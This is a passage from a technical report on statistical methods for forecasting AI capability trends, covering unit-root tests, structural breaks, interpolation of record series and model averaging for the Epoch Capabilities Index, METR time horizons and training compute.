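| A jump that leaves the pace unchanged | The other five | 181.7 | 8.1 | ±22.4 |
| The start of a faster trend | The last three | 188.9 | 3.8 | ±16.5 |

Counting the gain as an ordinary shock widens the range at every future date, because it raises the estimated size of future shocks in either direction. The gain no longer affects that estimate if it is counted as a break. Much of the narrowing in the last row comes from also leaving out the flat half-year of 2023.

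The 95% range shrinks less than the standard error does, because three changes leave only two degrees of freedom. The range therefore extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the forecast, compared with 2.6 for six changes. The standard error is also uncertain. The last three changes give a shock size of 1.25 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 7.9, which includes the 4.2 points estimated from all six. If all the scores come from Epoch's September edition, the standard error in the last row rises from 3.8 to 4.7 and the range widens to ±20.1.

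Leaving out a break also means assuming that no other break will occur before mid-2028. If jumps arrive at random, at the observed rate of one in six half-years, the chance of at least one more in the next four half-years is about 50%. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single event, but assuming a rate of zero is a poor guess too. The smaller standard error therefore measures uncertainty only while the present trend lasts.

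### Epoch AI's estimates of the break

Epoch AI's first published estimate used the 17 models that had set a record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 dates for the point where they met, and kept the date that gave the smallest total squared deviation. That date was 8 April 2024. Progress averaged 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

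Epoch compared the bent line with a single straight line using two standard measures, AIC and BIC, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the bend. Epoch then repeated the exercise on data resampled with replacement, which gave these 90% ranges:

| | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
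| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The whole range for the break date lies before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, but those models could still be the cause. The fitted lines have to meet at the break, so if the index jumped suddenly, the fit would place the break before the jump. The slope before the break is less certain than the slope after it because few benchmarks cover the oldest models. For example, Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-3.5's score runs from 104 to 122. Epoch reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

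A larger concern is that Epoch calculated AIC and BIC as if the deviations from each line were independent. A random walk often appears to bend even when it has no break. In a long random walk of T steps, with shocks of variance σ², the average squared deviation from a fitted line is about σ²T/15. Letting the line bend at the midpoint lowers this by σ²T/40, or three-eighths, and choosing the best-fitting date lowers it further. Epoch's AIC figures imply that its bend removed about 42% of the squared deviations. These calculations are original to this report, and the comparison is rough because Epoch has only 17 records, unevenly spaced. Still, an improvement of that size would be unsurprising if the index were a random walk with constant drift.

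Resampling does not rule out a random walk. It draws models one at a time and treats each as separate evidence about the trend, but in a random walk every later model inherits the shocks of the earlier ones. The trend with a bend had the better AIC in 90% of the resampled datasets, which shows that no single model produces the bend, but a random walk could give the same result.

This first analysis compared the bend only with a straight line and not with a smooth curve. The Epoch AI report of April 2026 filled that gap with its comparison of eight curves on four measures:

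- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools

The first three accelerated. Reasoning models jumped above the earlier trend and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several steepening curves also predicted well, so Epoch did not settle on a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggested this was because developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions, but it also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break confidently. The conclusions held under four ways of preparing the data.

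Epoch scored the curves on later data, a method known as *expanding-window validation*, but this does not fully guard against hindsight in the choice of curves. The first training window for the ECI ended in June 2024, when there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to, so no forecaster could then have used the curve that eventually scored best.

Neither analysis tested for persistence or included a random walk with constant drift, so both leave open whether 2024 was a break or a large shock.

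The ECI and METR's time horizons both accelerated, which gives some support to a real change in the trend. Epoch found that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. METR's own first estimate of a speed-up in 2024 rested on only six data points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, although a later update with longer tasks supported it. But *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that researchers design benchmarks in response to the models of the day, so a common measurement problem could explain the acceleration in both measures. The shape of METR's trend is also uncertain, since four models in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fit the past data equally well but give very different forecasts.

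### The compute trend of 2012 to 2018

Training compute shows how extending a recent, faster trend can go wrong. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is about 11.5-fold growth a year. OpenAI later added older systems and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012, so the fast trend seemed to begin with a clear break.

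Later estimates, based on more models and more years, range from four- to sixfold growth a year. For example, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that compute had doubled about every six months since around 2010, which is fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI's estimates for individual models give similar rates. Compute rose 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP) to GPT-4 in March 2023 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP). It rose 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4 in July 2025, although the Grok 4 figure is speculative.

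If compute had doubled every 3.4 months after GPT-3, a leading model released on the same day as Grok 4 would have used about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 170 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

Compute growth may have slowed after 2018, which would be a second break, or a few unusually large training runs may have made the first trend look steeper than it was. A forecaster in 2018 could not have ruled out either. Restarting the estimate in 2012 would have seemed reasonable, and it would have dropped the older, slower years, just as restarting the ECI trend in December 2024 drops the slow progress of 2023. The fast compute trend also had six years of data, more than three times as much as the ECI's line for reasoning models.

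## How records, interpolation and revised scales affect the tests

Unit-root, stationarity and long-memory methods assume one comparable observation per equal time step. AI data rarely come in that form. Developers release models at irregular dates, many analysts keep only record-setting models, and the organisations that publish scores revise them. Analysts have to convert the data into a regular series before testing it, and how they do so can change the result.

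### Records can only rise

A record series never falls, and its errors are mostly upward. Suppose five developers release equally capable models, and each score has an independent standard error of 1.8 points, roughly what Epoch's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro implies. The highest of the five scores will be about 2.1 points too high on average. With ten developers it will be about 2.8 points too high, so the record rises slightly as more developers compete, even if models don't improve. These figures and the other ECI calculations below are this report's own.

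From March 2023 to June 2026, 24 models set records on the ECI, with an average gain of about 1.6 points from one record to the next. That gain is smaller than the standard error of a single score, so some models probably set records by luck, although errors that models share cancel out in the comparison.

Keeping only records also makes temporary errors last longer. In an extreme case, 100 readings scatter independently around a flat line, so each deviation is gone by the next reading. The highest reading so far will rise about four times after the first reading and never fall. A test on the records would therefore mistake temporary deviations for permanent shocks.

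A rising trend limits the damage from a score that is too high by chance, because later models soon exceed it. If scores rise 14 points a year, a score 3 points too high delays the next record by up to 11 weeks. This delay matters a great deal in weekly data but much less in half-yearly data.

### Filling the gaps

Analysts have three common ways to make an irregular series regular. They can ignore the gaps and treat consecutive observations as equally spaced, carry the last value forward, or interpolate linearly between observations.

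Shin and Sarkar, in *Testing for a unit root in an AR(1) time series*, showed that irregular observation leaves the large-sample distributions of several unit-root estimators unchanged. Ryan and Giles (1998), in *Testing for Unit Roots With Missing Observations*, compared closing up the gaps, carrying values forward and interpolating. Only interpolation changed the Dickey-Fuller distribution in large samples, and closing up the gaps gave the most power overall. Giles (2012), in *Unit Root Tests With Missing Observations*, added that carrying values forward worked best for the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, but left open how missing observations affect the KPSS test.

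These results are only loosely relevant to AI records. The simulations Giles described were missing at most a third of their observations, whereas carrying the 24 ECI records forward gives about 1,180 daily values, 98% of which are copies. Closing up the gaps would treat the records as evenly spaced, so a record that lasted a week would count the same as one that lasted most of a year.

The table shows how copied values affect the tests, using the seven half-yearly ECI scores. It reports the basic Dickey-Fuller test and KPSS, both without lags, rerun after filling in the months between the scores.

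| Series | Values | Dickey-Fuller (5% critical value) | KPSS (5% critical value 0.146) | Result at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-yearly | 7 | −3.33 (−4.60) | 0.10 | Neither null rejected |
| Monthly, carried forward | 37 | −2.78 (−3.54) | 0.38 | Unit root |
| Monthly, interpolated | 37 | −3.58 (−3.54) | 0.41 | Both nulls rejected |

All three rows contain the same information. Carrying values forward leaves only five of the 36 monthly changes different from zero, but the critical value moves closer to zero as if all 36 were separate evidence. Interpolation turns each half-year's gain into six identical monthly gains, which the regression treats as independent, so the standard error is too small. With daily interpolation, the statistic would reach about −15.

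The KPSS test has the opposite bias. Its running total includes every copy, so without lags the statistic grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies. With daily values, it would exceed 10. An analyst can largely offset this by using enough lags to cover the same span of calendar time.

Linearly interpolating monthly values between independent half-yearly deviations gives neighbouring months a correlation of 0.96. The variance also rises and falls in a regular cycle, because the midpoint between two independent readings has half their variance. Dezhbakhsh and Levy (1994), in *Periodic properties of interpolated time series*, derived both effects for trend-stationary series and warned that standard unit-root tests may be invalid on interpolated data.

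The ECI example fits this account. The half-yearly regression implies that almost none of a deviation survives six months, while the interpolated one implies that 39% does. The interpolated series is more persistent, but the test still rejects a unit root because the standard error is far too small.

Interpolating a random walk can raise or lower its measured persistence. *Interpolation and Shock Persistence of Prewar U.S. Macroeconomic Time Series* (Dezhbakhsh and Levy, 2022) used the *variance ratio*, which divides the variance of changes over s periods by s times the variance of one-period changes. The ratio equals 1 for a random walk. Interpolation lowered it in that paper, but the method also added noise to each interpolated value, which inflates the one-period changes. Without that noise, monthly interpolation between half-yearly values raises the ratio from 1 to about 4. The abstract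 of *Interpolation and Prewar-Postwar Output Volatility and Shock-Persistence Debate* (Dezhbakhsh and Levy, 2026) likewise reports that linear interpolation increases persistence and reduces volatility, for both stationary and nonstationary series.

The local Whittle estimate of d has a standard error of 0.09 for the 1,180 daily values, where the square-root rule allows 34 frequencies, and 0.25 for the 24 records, where it allows four. The extra precision is false because 23 of the 34 frequencies have cycles shorter than about 100 days. Records arrive every 51 days on average, so cycles that short carry almost no information about progress.

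At those frequencies, the periodogram mainly reflects how the gaps were filled. Carrying values forward produces a staircase, whose periodogram falls roughly in proportion to λ^(−2), as it would at d = 1. Linear interpolation produces joined line segments, whose periodogram falls roughly as λ^(−4), as at d = 2. Whatever the true d, carrying values forward therefore pulls the estimate towards 1, and interpolation pulls it towards 2.

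**Epoch's four versions.** For its April 2026 comparison of trend curves, Epoch AI prepared each measure in four ways.

| Version | What it contains | Problem for a persistence test |
|---|---|---|
| State of the art on release | Models that beat every earlier one | Irregular dates, no falls |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Irregular dates, several developers mixed |
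| Daily maximum | Best score so far on each day | Mostly copies |
| Daily interpolated | Straight lines between records | Artificial autocorrelation |

Epoch used interpolation so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress, which is reasonable for comparing the shapes of curves. To check whether its rankings depended on a few observations, it dropped blocks of 10% of the days instead of single days. This is sensible because neighbouring days are nearly identical.

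A persistence test needs more care because an interpolated value also depends on the next record, so a hindcast that uses such values relies on information that nobody had at the time. Named releases are the best starting point of the four because disappointing models stay in the data.

### Training compute: many models, no single series

Epoch's compute data are a scatter of models by release date, and several models may share a week. Its database held 796 notable models when *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) drew on it. The usual analysis fits a line to the logarithm of compute:

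log₁₀ C_i = a + bt_i + u_i

Here C_i is the compute for model i, t_i is its publication date and 10^b is the yearly growth factor. Researchers have long estimated compute growth this way, with different choices of models and dates. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval from 3.7 to 4.6. For the period since February 2022 alone, the estimate is 4.4-fold, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

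The standard formula for such an interval assumes that the deviations u_i are independent. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* makes the same assumption when it resamples models to estimate when two fitted trends will cross. If a chip shortage holds back every developer in the same year, their models are not independent evidence about the trend.

Even a weak correlation between models released in the same year widens the confidence interval for the slope. If there are 30 models a year and the deviations of any two from the same year have a correlation of 0.1, the slope's standard error should be √(1 + 29 × 0.1), or about 2.0, times what it would be if the models were independent. An interval of 3.7 to 4.6 calculated assuming independence would widen to about 3.3 to 5.1, and it would be wider if the shared deviations persisted from year to year.

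Running a Dickey-Fuller test on AI models in order of release does not avoid the problem. A small academic model may follow a very large commercial one, so most changes in compute would reverse at the next release. The test would then tend to reject a unit root even if the industry's overall level of compute followed a random walk. In the noisy-level model, differences between projects act as measurement error, and here they would be much larger than the permanent shocks.

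One alternative is to follow only the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling* analysis finds that frontier models' compute grew 4.8-fold a year (90% interval 4.1 to 5.6), compared with 4.1-fold for all notable models, although the samples may cover different years. Epoch AI also found no statistically significant difference in the slope whether it used the top 5, 10 or 15 models. This supports the estimated growth rate but is not evidence about whether shocks persist.

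In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg plots the largest estimate to date for each month since 2010. The series is regular but has all the problems of records. Poleg also warns that estimates for undisclosed models can be revised, so a single overestimate can remain the record for months, then drop out of the series when Epoch corrects it.

Missing data make the recent end of the series less reliable. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would have been five times bigger by then. In a test, the flat year would look like a large negative shock or a break, but developers may have stopped publishing enough information for an estimate.

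In the preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026 to measure how sparse compute records have become. Compute estimates exist for all 35 *open-weight* systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones. None of the sample's closed 2026 releases has an estimate.

The missing systems are not a random selection, so leaving them out can distort the trend. If closed models use five times as much compute as open ones, and a sample goes from half closed to entirely open, the geometric mean of compute falls by a factor of √5. At a growth rate of fivefold per year, that looks like half a year of lost growth.

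The gaps also rule out any useful test of whether compute and capability move together. METR has published 50% time horizons for 26 of Costa's systems, all closed, but only seven of these also have a compute estimate. Costa fitted a line through the seven but treated it as descriptive only.

### Scores that approach 100%

The ECI is based on an S-curve that relates capability to benchmark score and flattens near 100%. On this curve, a small gain in capability raises the score in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers, so the same gain raises the score about 13 times as much at 50% as at 98%. Capability shocks of constant size therefore seem to fade as scores approach 100%, and the variance of score changes cannot be constant.

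The *logit transformation* removes this compression by replacing p with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. However, it magnifies sampling error near the ceiling. On a benchmark with 200 independent questions, the standard error is 0.14 logits at 50% and 0.51 at 98%, so an analyst who tests logits should give high scores less weight.

A perfect score has no finite logit. The usual fix adds half a question to the counts of both right and wrong answers, so the result depends on the length of the benchmark. A perfect score gets a logit of 4.6 with 50 questions and 6.0 with 200.

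Some benchmarks also have a ceiling below 100% because a few questions are unanswerable. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of questions, the logit of the score levels off at 2.9 however capable the models become. For its WeirdML index, Epoch subtracted the guessing rate from each score and divided the result by the difference between the highest achievable score and the guessing rate. This rescaling helps only if the analyst knows both limits.

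**Unit-root tests with bounds.** A limit can also make a random walk look stationary, because the series has to turn back or stop at the limit. Cavaliere and Xu (2014), in *Testing for unit roots in bounded time series*, warned that conventional tests reject a true unit root too often on bounded series, and that more data does not fix this.

Cavaliere and Xu adapted the ADF test and the related M tests, and found the critical values by simulation. The analyst simulates many random walks confined between the same limits as the data, calculates the test statistic for each, and takes the 5% point of the results as the critical value. Cavaliere and Xu found that the tests performed well in finite simulated samples and applied them to American interest rates. *boundedur* (Alkhalaf, 2026) implements the tests in the programming language R for either a lower bound alone or both bounds.

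Bounded tests suit a series that wanders between limits, as interest rates do. A benchmark score usually climbs once from near 0% to near 100% and stays there. A straight trend line fits that path badly. The bend in the path makes a unit root harder to reject, while the ceiling makes it easier to reject. Bounded tests correct for the ceiling but not the bend. It is better to test persistence on the part of the record well inside the limits, or on an index such as the ECI that combines benchmarks of different difficulty.

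### When the measuring scale changes

Benchmarks change as models improve, and a new version may stretch the scale as well as shift it. Costa checked this for METR's move from its first task suite, Time Horizon 1.0, to the larger Time Horizon 1.1. Seven models have horizons on both. He fitted

log₂(new horizon) = α + β log₂(old horizon)

If β is 1, every horizon changes by the same factor and the growth rate stays the same. The estimate of β was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a model four doublings ahead of another on the old suite would be about 4.8 doublings ahead on the new one.

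Joining old horizons for early models to new horizons for later ones would therefore create a false acceleration. A doubling time of seven months would appear to fall to 5.8 months at the join, and a test for structural breaks might well detect this false change.

The estimate is uncertain. Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, so no single model produced the result. But Costa calculated that a comparison of seven models has only a 63% chance of detecting a slope of this size, and that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. His regression also treats the old horizons as exact, but independent errors in them would bias the slope downwards.

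The apparent stretching can also depend on how the scores are transformed. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 for raw percentages but 0.98 for logits, so the stretch appears only in the raw scores.

A scale can change even when the tasks stay the same. Until 3 March 2026, METR's formula mistakenly included a penalty on steep success curves. The penalty generally lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, so it exaggerated the growth between them. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which is 0.32 doublings, or about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

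The newest horizons remain the most sensitive to such choices. METR found that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. It also refitted Claude Opus 4.6's results as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were better, the fitted curve became steeper and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This sensitivity is a problem for random-walk forecasts, which start from the latest value.

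Few independent measurements are available to check these changes. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 quantitative results on capability, efficiency and real-world effects come from METR's programme. This partly reflects how he chose the sample, but an error in METR's method would affect all 52.

### Building a series the tests can use

The simplest remedy is to record the best score at fixed intervals, on dates chosen in advance, as the half-yearly ECI example does. The interval should be long enough for several releases, so that few values merely repeat the previous one and later models have time to beat a score that was high by luck. This loses some detail, but most of the extra values in a daily series are repeats. For training runs, a yearly median of log compute would serve the same purpose if the mix of developers stayed similar.

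**State-space models.** A *state-space model* separates a hidden level from the observations, so it can use the actual release dates without filling any gaps. Extending the noisy-level model to a gap of Δ years gives

L(t + Δ) = L(t) + μΔ + η, with variance κ²Δ

y = L + ε, with variance R

where μ is now the drift per year. The hidden level becomes less certain as time passes, so a new score counts for more after a long gap. The share of each surprise that the forecaster carries forward is P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the predicted level.

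The earlier estimates for the ECI imply a measurement variance R of about 3.2 and permanent shocks that add 11.2 to P every half-year. If P was 2.6 just after the last score, a new score arriving one month later would have a weight of 58%, and one arriving six months later would have 81%.

If deviations from a fixed line fade exponentially, the share left after a gap of Δ is e^(−kΔ), so a single value of k covers irregular gaps. A unit root corresponds to k = 0. If half of a deviation remains after six months, 82% remains after a typical 51-day gap between records. The model can also include every release instead of only the records, and can shift and stretch the scale separately for each version of a benchmark, but each addition needs more data to estimate.

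Analysts should save each published edition of the data, known as a *vintage*, and run each test within one vintage. If a test mixes vintages, a revision can look like a shock. Costa recommends that forecasters set the rules for a backtest in advance and check how often their forecast intervals contain the outcome after the measurements change.

A fair hindcast uses only the scores available on the forecast date, including any later found to be wrong. The analyst can then compare the forecast with both the first published outcome and the latest revision. These two outcomes can differ substantially, as they do for the ECI's gain in the first half of 2026.

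## Forecasting when the tests cannot decide

Neither test on the seven ECI scores rejects its null hypothesis, so a forecaster has to predict without knowing whether the index follows a fixed trend line or a random walk with drift. The chance that the best ECI score is still below 180 in mid-2028 is 10% with the trend line and 27% with the random walk, although both central forecasts cross 180 in late 2027.

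A forecaster can still use a test to pick the model, difference the data by default, average several models, or choose a model by its past forecast errors. With seven scores, a standard unit-root test, default differencing and past errors all lead to the random walk, but none provides strong evidence for it. Averaging makes the published forecast reflect uncertainty about which model is right. The ECI calculations below are original.

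### Letting a test pick the model

A weak test can still be a useful way to choose a forecasting model, because the true model does not always forecast best. Diebold and Kilian (1999), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, simulated trending series of 25 to 1,000 observations in which the carry-over φ from one deviation to the next was 0.5, 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 or 1. They forecast each series 1 to 100 periods ahead and compared the mean squared errors of three rules over 20,000 trials:

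- always use a random walk with drift
- always fit a trend line and estimate φ
- run a Dickey-Fuller test at the 5% level, and use the random walk unless the test rejects a unit root

Testing for a unit root first did as well as or better than always differencing in almost every setting. When φ was 0.5, differencing would have made the forecasts much worse, but the test nearly always rejected the unit root and so prevented it. The test rarely rejected when φ was close to 1, but a random walk was then a good approximation.

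The comparison with always fitting a trend was closer. In short series, least squares tends to underestimate φ and occasionally puts it above 1, which makes the forecast explode. Imposing a unit root avoids both problems, so the random walk often forecast better even when φ was 0.97. Testing first did worse in an intermediate range, where the trend model was already accurate but the test was too weak to select it. Diebold and Kilian repeated the exercise with settings typical of each data frequency.

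| Data | Observations | Periods ahead | When testing first beats always fitting a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 40–160 | 1–100 | φ of 0.97 or more, or 0.9 with up to 70 observations |
| Quarterly | 80–200 | 1–16 | φ of 0.97 or more |
| Monthly | 240–480 | 1–48 | φ of 0.99 or more |
| Daily | 360–720 | 1–90 | φ of 1, or 0.99 with fewer than 600 observations |

This advice is hard to apply to the ECI, because the series has only seven scores, while the shortest simulated series had 25 observations. The forecaster also needs a rough idea of φ to use the table. The Dickey-Fuller test does not reject a unit root in the ECI scores, so the rule selects the random walk. But KPSS does not reject stationarity, so a forecaster who applied the same rule to KPSS would select the trend line. The choice of null hypothesis therefore determines the model. Diebold and Kilian thought that tests with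 a stationary null might improve on always fitting a trend, but cautioned that the false-rejection rates of these tests are far from their nominal levels in finite samples.

They measured the accuracy of the central forecast, which hardly differs between the two ECI models, but not how often the resulting intervals contained the outcome. A forecaster who tests first and then publishes only the chosen model's interval leaves out the chance that the test led to the wrong model.

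### Taking differences by default

The usual argument for differencing by default is that trends break. Clements and Hendry note that imposing a unit root makes a model more robust to structural breaks when a forecaster makes repeated forecasts from successive dates. (They name the trend-stationary model as the more robust one, evidently by mistake.) Their paper doesn't cover breaks, so the claim rests on earlier work they cite.

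The ECI example shows how the advantage arises. Suppose the index follows its trend exactly until June 2026, then either jumps by 5 points or starts growing 2 points per half-year faster. After each new reading, the forecaster re-estimates both models and uses them to forecast the next reading. The table gives the actual value minus each model's forecast.

| Readings since the break | 5-point jump: trend line | 5-point jump: random walk | Faster pace: trend line | Faster pace: random walk |
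|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

The random walk starts from the latest reading, so its forecasts reflect a jump immediately. The fitted line's forecasts recover within three readings, but only because the record is so short. After the pace of the trend changes, the line's error grows with each reading, while the random walk's error gradually shrinks.

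In a long record, wrongly differencing is also safer than wrongly fitting a line, at least over short horizons. Forecasting a series as a random walk when it follows a fixed line doubles the expected squared error, whereas Clements and Hendry's formulas imply that fitting a line to a random walk multiplies it by about 4.4, with 100 observations and a forecast four steps ahead. With seven scores, the two mistakes increase the error by almost the same factor.

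So the case for differencing the ECI depends on how likely another break is. A forecaster who expects more developments like the arrival of reasoning models has good reason to prefer the random walk, but should state that expectation as an assumption because it does not come from the unit-root test.

### Averaging the models

A forecaster who cannot choose can publish a weighted mixture. If w is the weight on the random walk, the probability of any outcome is

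P = w × P(random walk) + (1 − w) × P(trend line)

and the 95% range runs between the points that leave 2.5% of the mixture on either side. For mid-2028, the mixtures are:

| Weight on the random walk | Chance that the index is below 180 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 174.0 to 201.6 |
| 25% | 15% | 168.6 to 206.0 |
| 50% | 19% | 164.5 to 209.7 |
| 75% | 23% | 161.5 to 212.6 |
| 100% | 27% | 159.1 to 214.9 |

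The probability changes linearly with the weight on the random walk, while the range widens nonlinearly. Even a 25% weight makes the range more than a third wider than the trend line's alone, because nearly all the extreme outcomes come from the wider model. A forecaster who is fairly confident in a fixed trend should therefore still publish a range considerably wider than ±13.8 points.

New scores should change the weights, but only slowly. For the end of December 2026, the trend line predicts 167.9 and the random walk 168.6. Both forecasts are roughly one average half-year's gain above the June 2026 score, Claude Fable 5's 162.5. If the December score is 168, equal weights should become 53% for the line and 47% for the random walk. If it is 175, much higher than both models predict, they should become 43% and 57%. A record set before December can't establish which forecasting model is better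 either, since another AI model may beat it by the end of the year.

**A prior on d.** In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, Müller and Watson (2016) forecast the average growth of American economic series over the next 10 to 75 years. They averaged over a continuous range of persistence, measured by d, instead of over two models. To keep short-run movements from distorting the result, they reduced each series to its average and its 12 slowest cosine waves. They gave every d between −0.4 and 1 equal weight at the start, then reweighted each value by how well it fitted the waves.

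This procedure guarantees the stated coverage only on average across the prior. For a forecast half as long as the record, the 90% intervals contained the outcome 81% of the time at the least favourable value of d. Müller and Watson therefore widened the intervals until coverage reached 90% for every d in the range and for a broader family of models.

They tested both versions on daily Treasury bill rates, using 260 days of data to forecast the average over the next 130. The 90% intervals contained the actual average 73% of the time with the prior alone and 85% after widening. Ignoring persistence by assuming d = 0 was a far larger error than choosing an imperfect prior, since those intervals contained the average only 24% of the time.

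Two features of the method limit its use for AI. Six changes in the ECI allow at most five cosine waves instead of 12. The method's prior on growth rates corresponds to d between 0.6 and 2 for levels, so it gives no weight to a fixed line with independent shocks (d = 0). A forecaster can't include the fixed line simply by widening the prior, because the theory behind the method requires d above −0.5 for growth rates, and the fixed line has d = −1.

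A cruder mixture is possible for the ECI. The earlier ranges for mid-2028 assumed a known slope and a shock size of 4 points, and they ran from ±7.8 at d = 0 to ±19.5 at d = 1.2. Mixing the forecasts for d = 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1 and 1.2 with equal weights gives ±14.3, close to the ±15.7 for a random walk. As in the mixture of two models, most of the width comes from the persistent cases.

Neither kind of averaging corrects for a change in volatility. Müller and Watson used growth in 1901–1946 to calculate a 67% interval for average American growth over the next 46 years, which ran from 0.1% to 3.7% a year. With the lower volatility of the post-war period, the interval would have been 1.3% to 2.4%. Growth actually averaged 2.1%. The ECI's uneven gains in 2023 and 2024 may also make its intervals too wide, but nobody knows whether the index will stay as steady as it has been since then, just as forecasters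 in 1946 could not have known that volatility would fall.

### Choosing by past errors

Forecasters can also skip the tests and use whichever model has forecast best. In the largest relevant comparison, *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) used 136 economic series, covering ten variables in up to 18 countries over roughly 150 years. Starting with the first 48 years of each series, they forecast its average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. They counted how often 68% intervals from six models contained the outcome. The table gives median coverage for four of the models.

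| Model | Stationary variables, 10 years | Stationary variables, 25 years | Non-stationary variables, 10 years | Non-stationary variables, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant average, independent shocks | 50% | 42% | 13% | 9% |
| First-order autoregression | 70% | 66% | 55% | 40% |
| Müller and Watson's prior on d | 73% | 67% | 56% | 39% |
| Random walk | 95% | 98% | 70% | 72% |

The stationary variables include growth in output and productivity, and the non-stationary ones include interest rates. No model suited both groups, and none was well calibrated at a 50-year horizon.

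The first row matters most for AI forecasts. For variables that trend upwards, Lunsford and West modelled growth rates, and constant average growth with independent shocks is equivalent to a random walk with drift in the level. This model did about as well as the better ones for growth in output and productivity, which has little autocorrelation. But its intervals were often too narrow, because growth in many variables stays high or low for years. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs had the same problem. Lunsford and West did not test a fixed trend line, so their results don't show whether it is better or worse than the random walk, but they do show that the uncertainty can be greater than the random walk's interval implies.

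Wide intervals can have good coverage without being informative, so Lunsford and West also used the *Winkler score*, which is the length of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. If the ECI reaches 190 in mid-2028, the trend line's interval will score 27.6 and the random walk's 55.8. If it reaches 205, it will be 3.4 points outside the trend line's interval, which will score 164, while the random walk's score will still be 55.8.

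The ECI allows three one-step hindcasts if the forecaster accepts as few as four scores to estimate each model.

| Forecast for | Actual score | Trend line | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 148.0 | 144.8 | 148.3 |
| December 2025 | 154.7 | 152.9 | 153.6 |
| June 2026 | 162.5 | 160.2 | 160.5 |

The random walk was closer every time, with a typical error of 1.4 points, compared with 2.5 for the other model. But if the two models were equally good, the random walk would still have a one in eight chance of being closer every time. Most of its lead comes from the first forecast, made just after the jump in late 2024. The hindcasts also use recent editions of the index, not the scores available on each date.

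These one-step errors are weak evidence about the accuracy of a two-year forecast. The only hindcast as long as the forecast for mid-2028 starts in June 2024 and is based on three scores. For June 2026, the line would have predicted 137.7 and the random walk 138.4, both more than 24 points too low.

Some researchers replace their benchmark model only if a rival beats it by a statistically significant margin, a practice that Costantini and Kunst (2020) examined in *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models*. With three hindcasts, almost no margin would be significant, so researchers would keep the benchmark by default. The unit-root test has the same problem, because the null hypothesis determines the model.

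### Curve shape or persistent shocks

Everything so far assumes a straight trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* relaxes that assumption for METR's time horizons, using a method from educational testing that estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Ability can follow one of four curves over time. The curves fit about equally well, but three of them give quite different dates for reaching a 50% time horizon of one month or 125 years.

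| Curve | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |

The fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches either horizon. A reader of the analysis later fitted a line with one bend, which fell in early 2024. In a comparison with the straight line, the bent line received 64% of the weight, which the reader considered only slight support for the bend.

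The intervals allow each AI model to be somewhat better or worse than the curve predicts for its release date. But the analysis appears to treat these deviations as independent, so one model beating the curve does not make the next more likely to do so. If some deviations persist, the intervals are therefore too narrow, as are Epoch's intervals for the ECI. According to the analysis, they are also too narrow because it treats the human completion times as exact.

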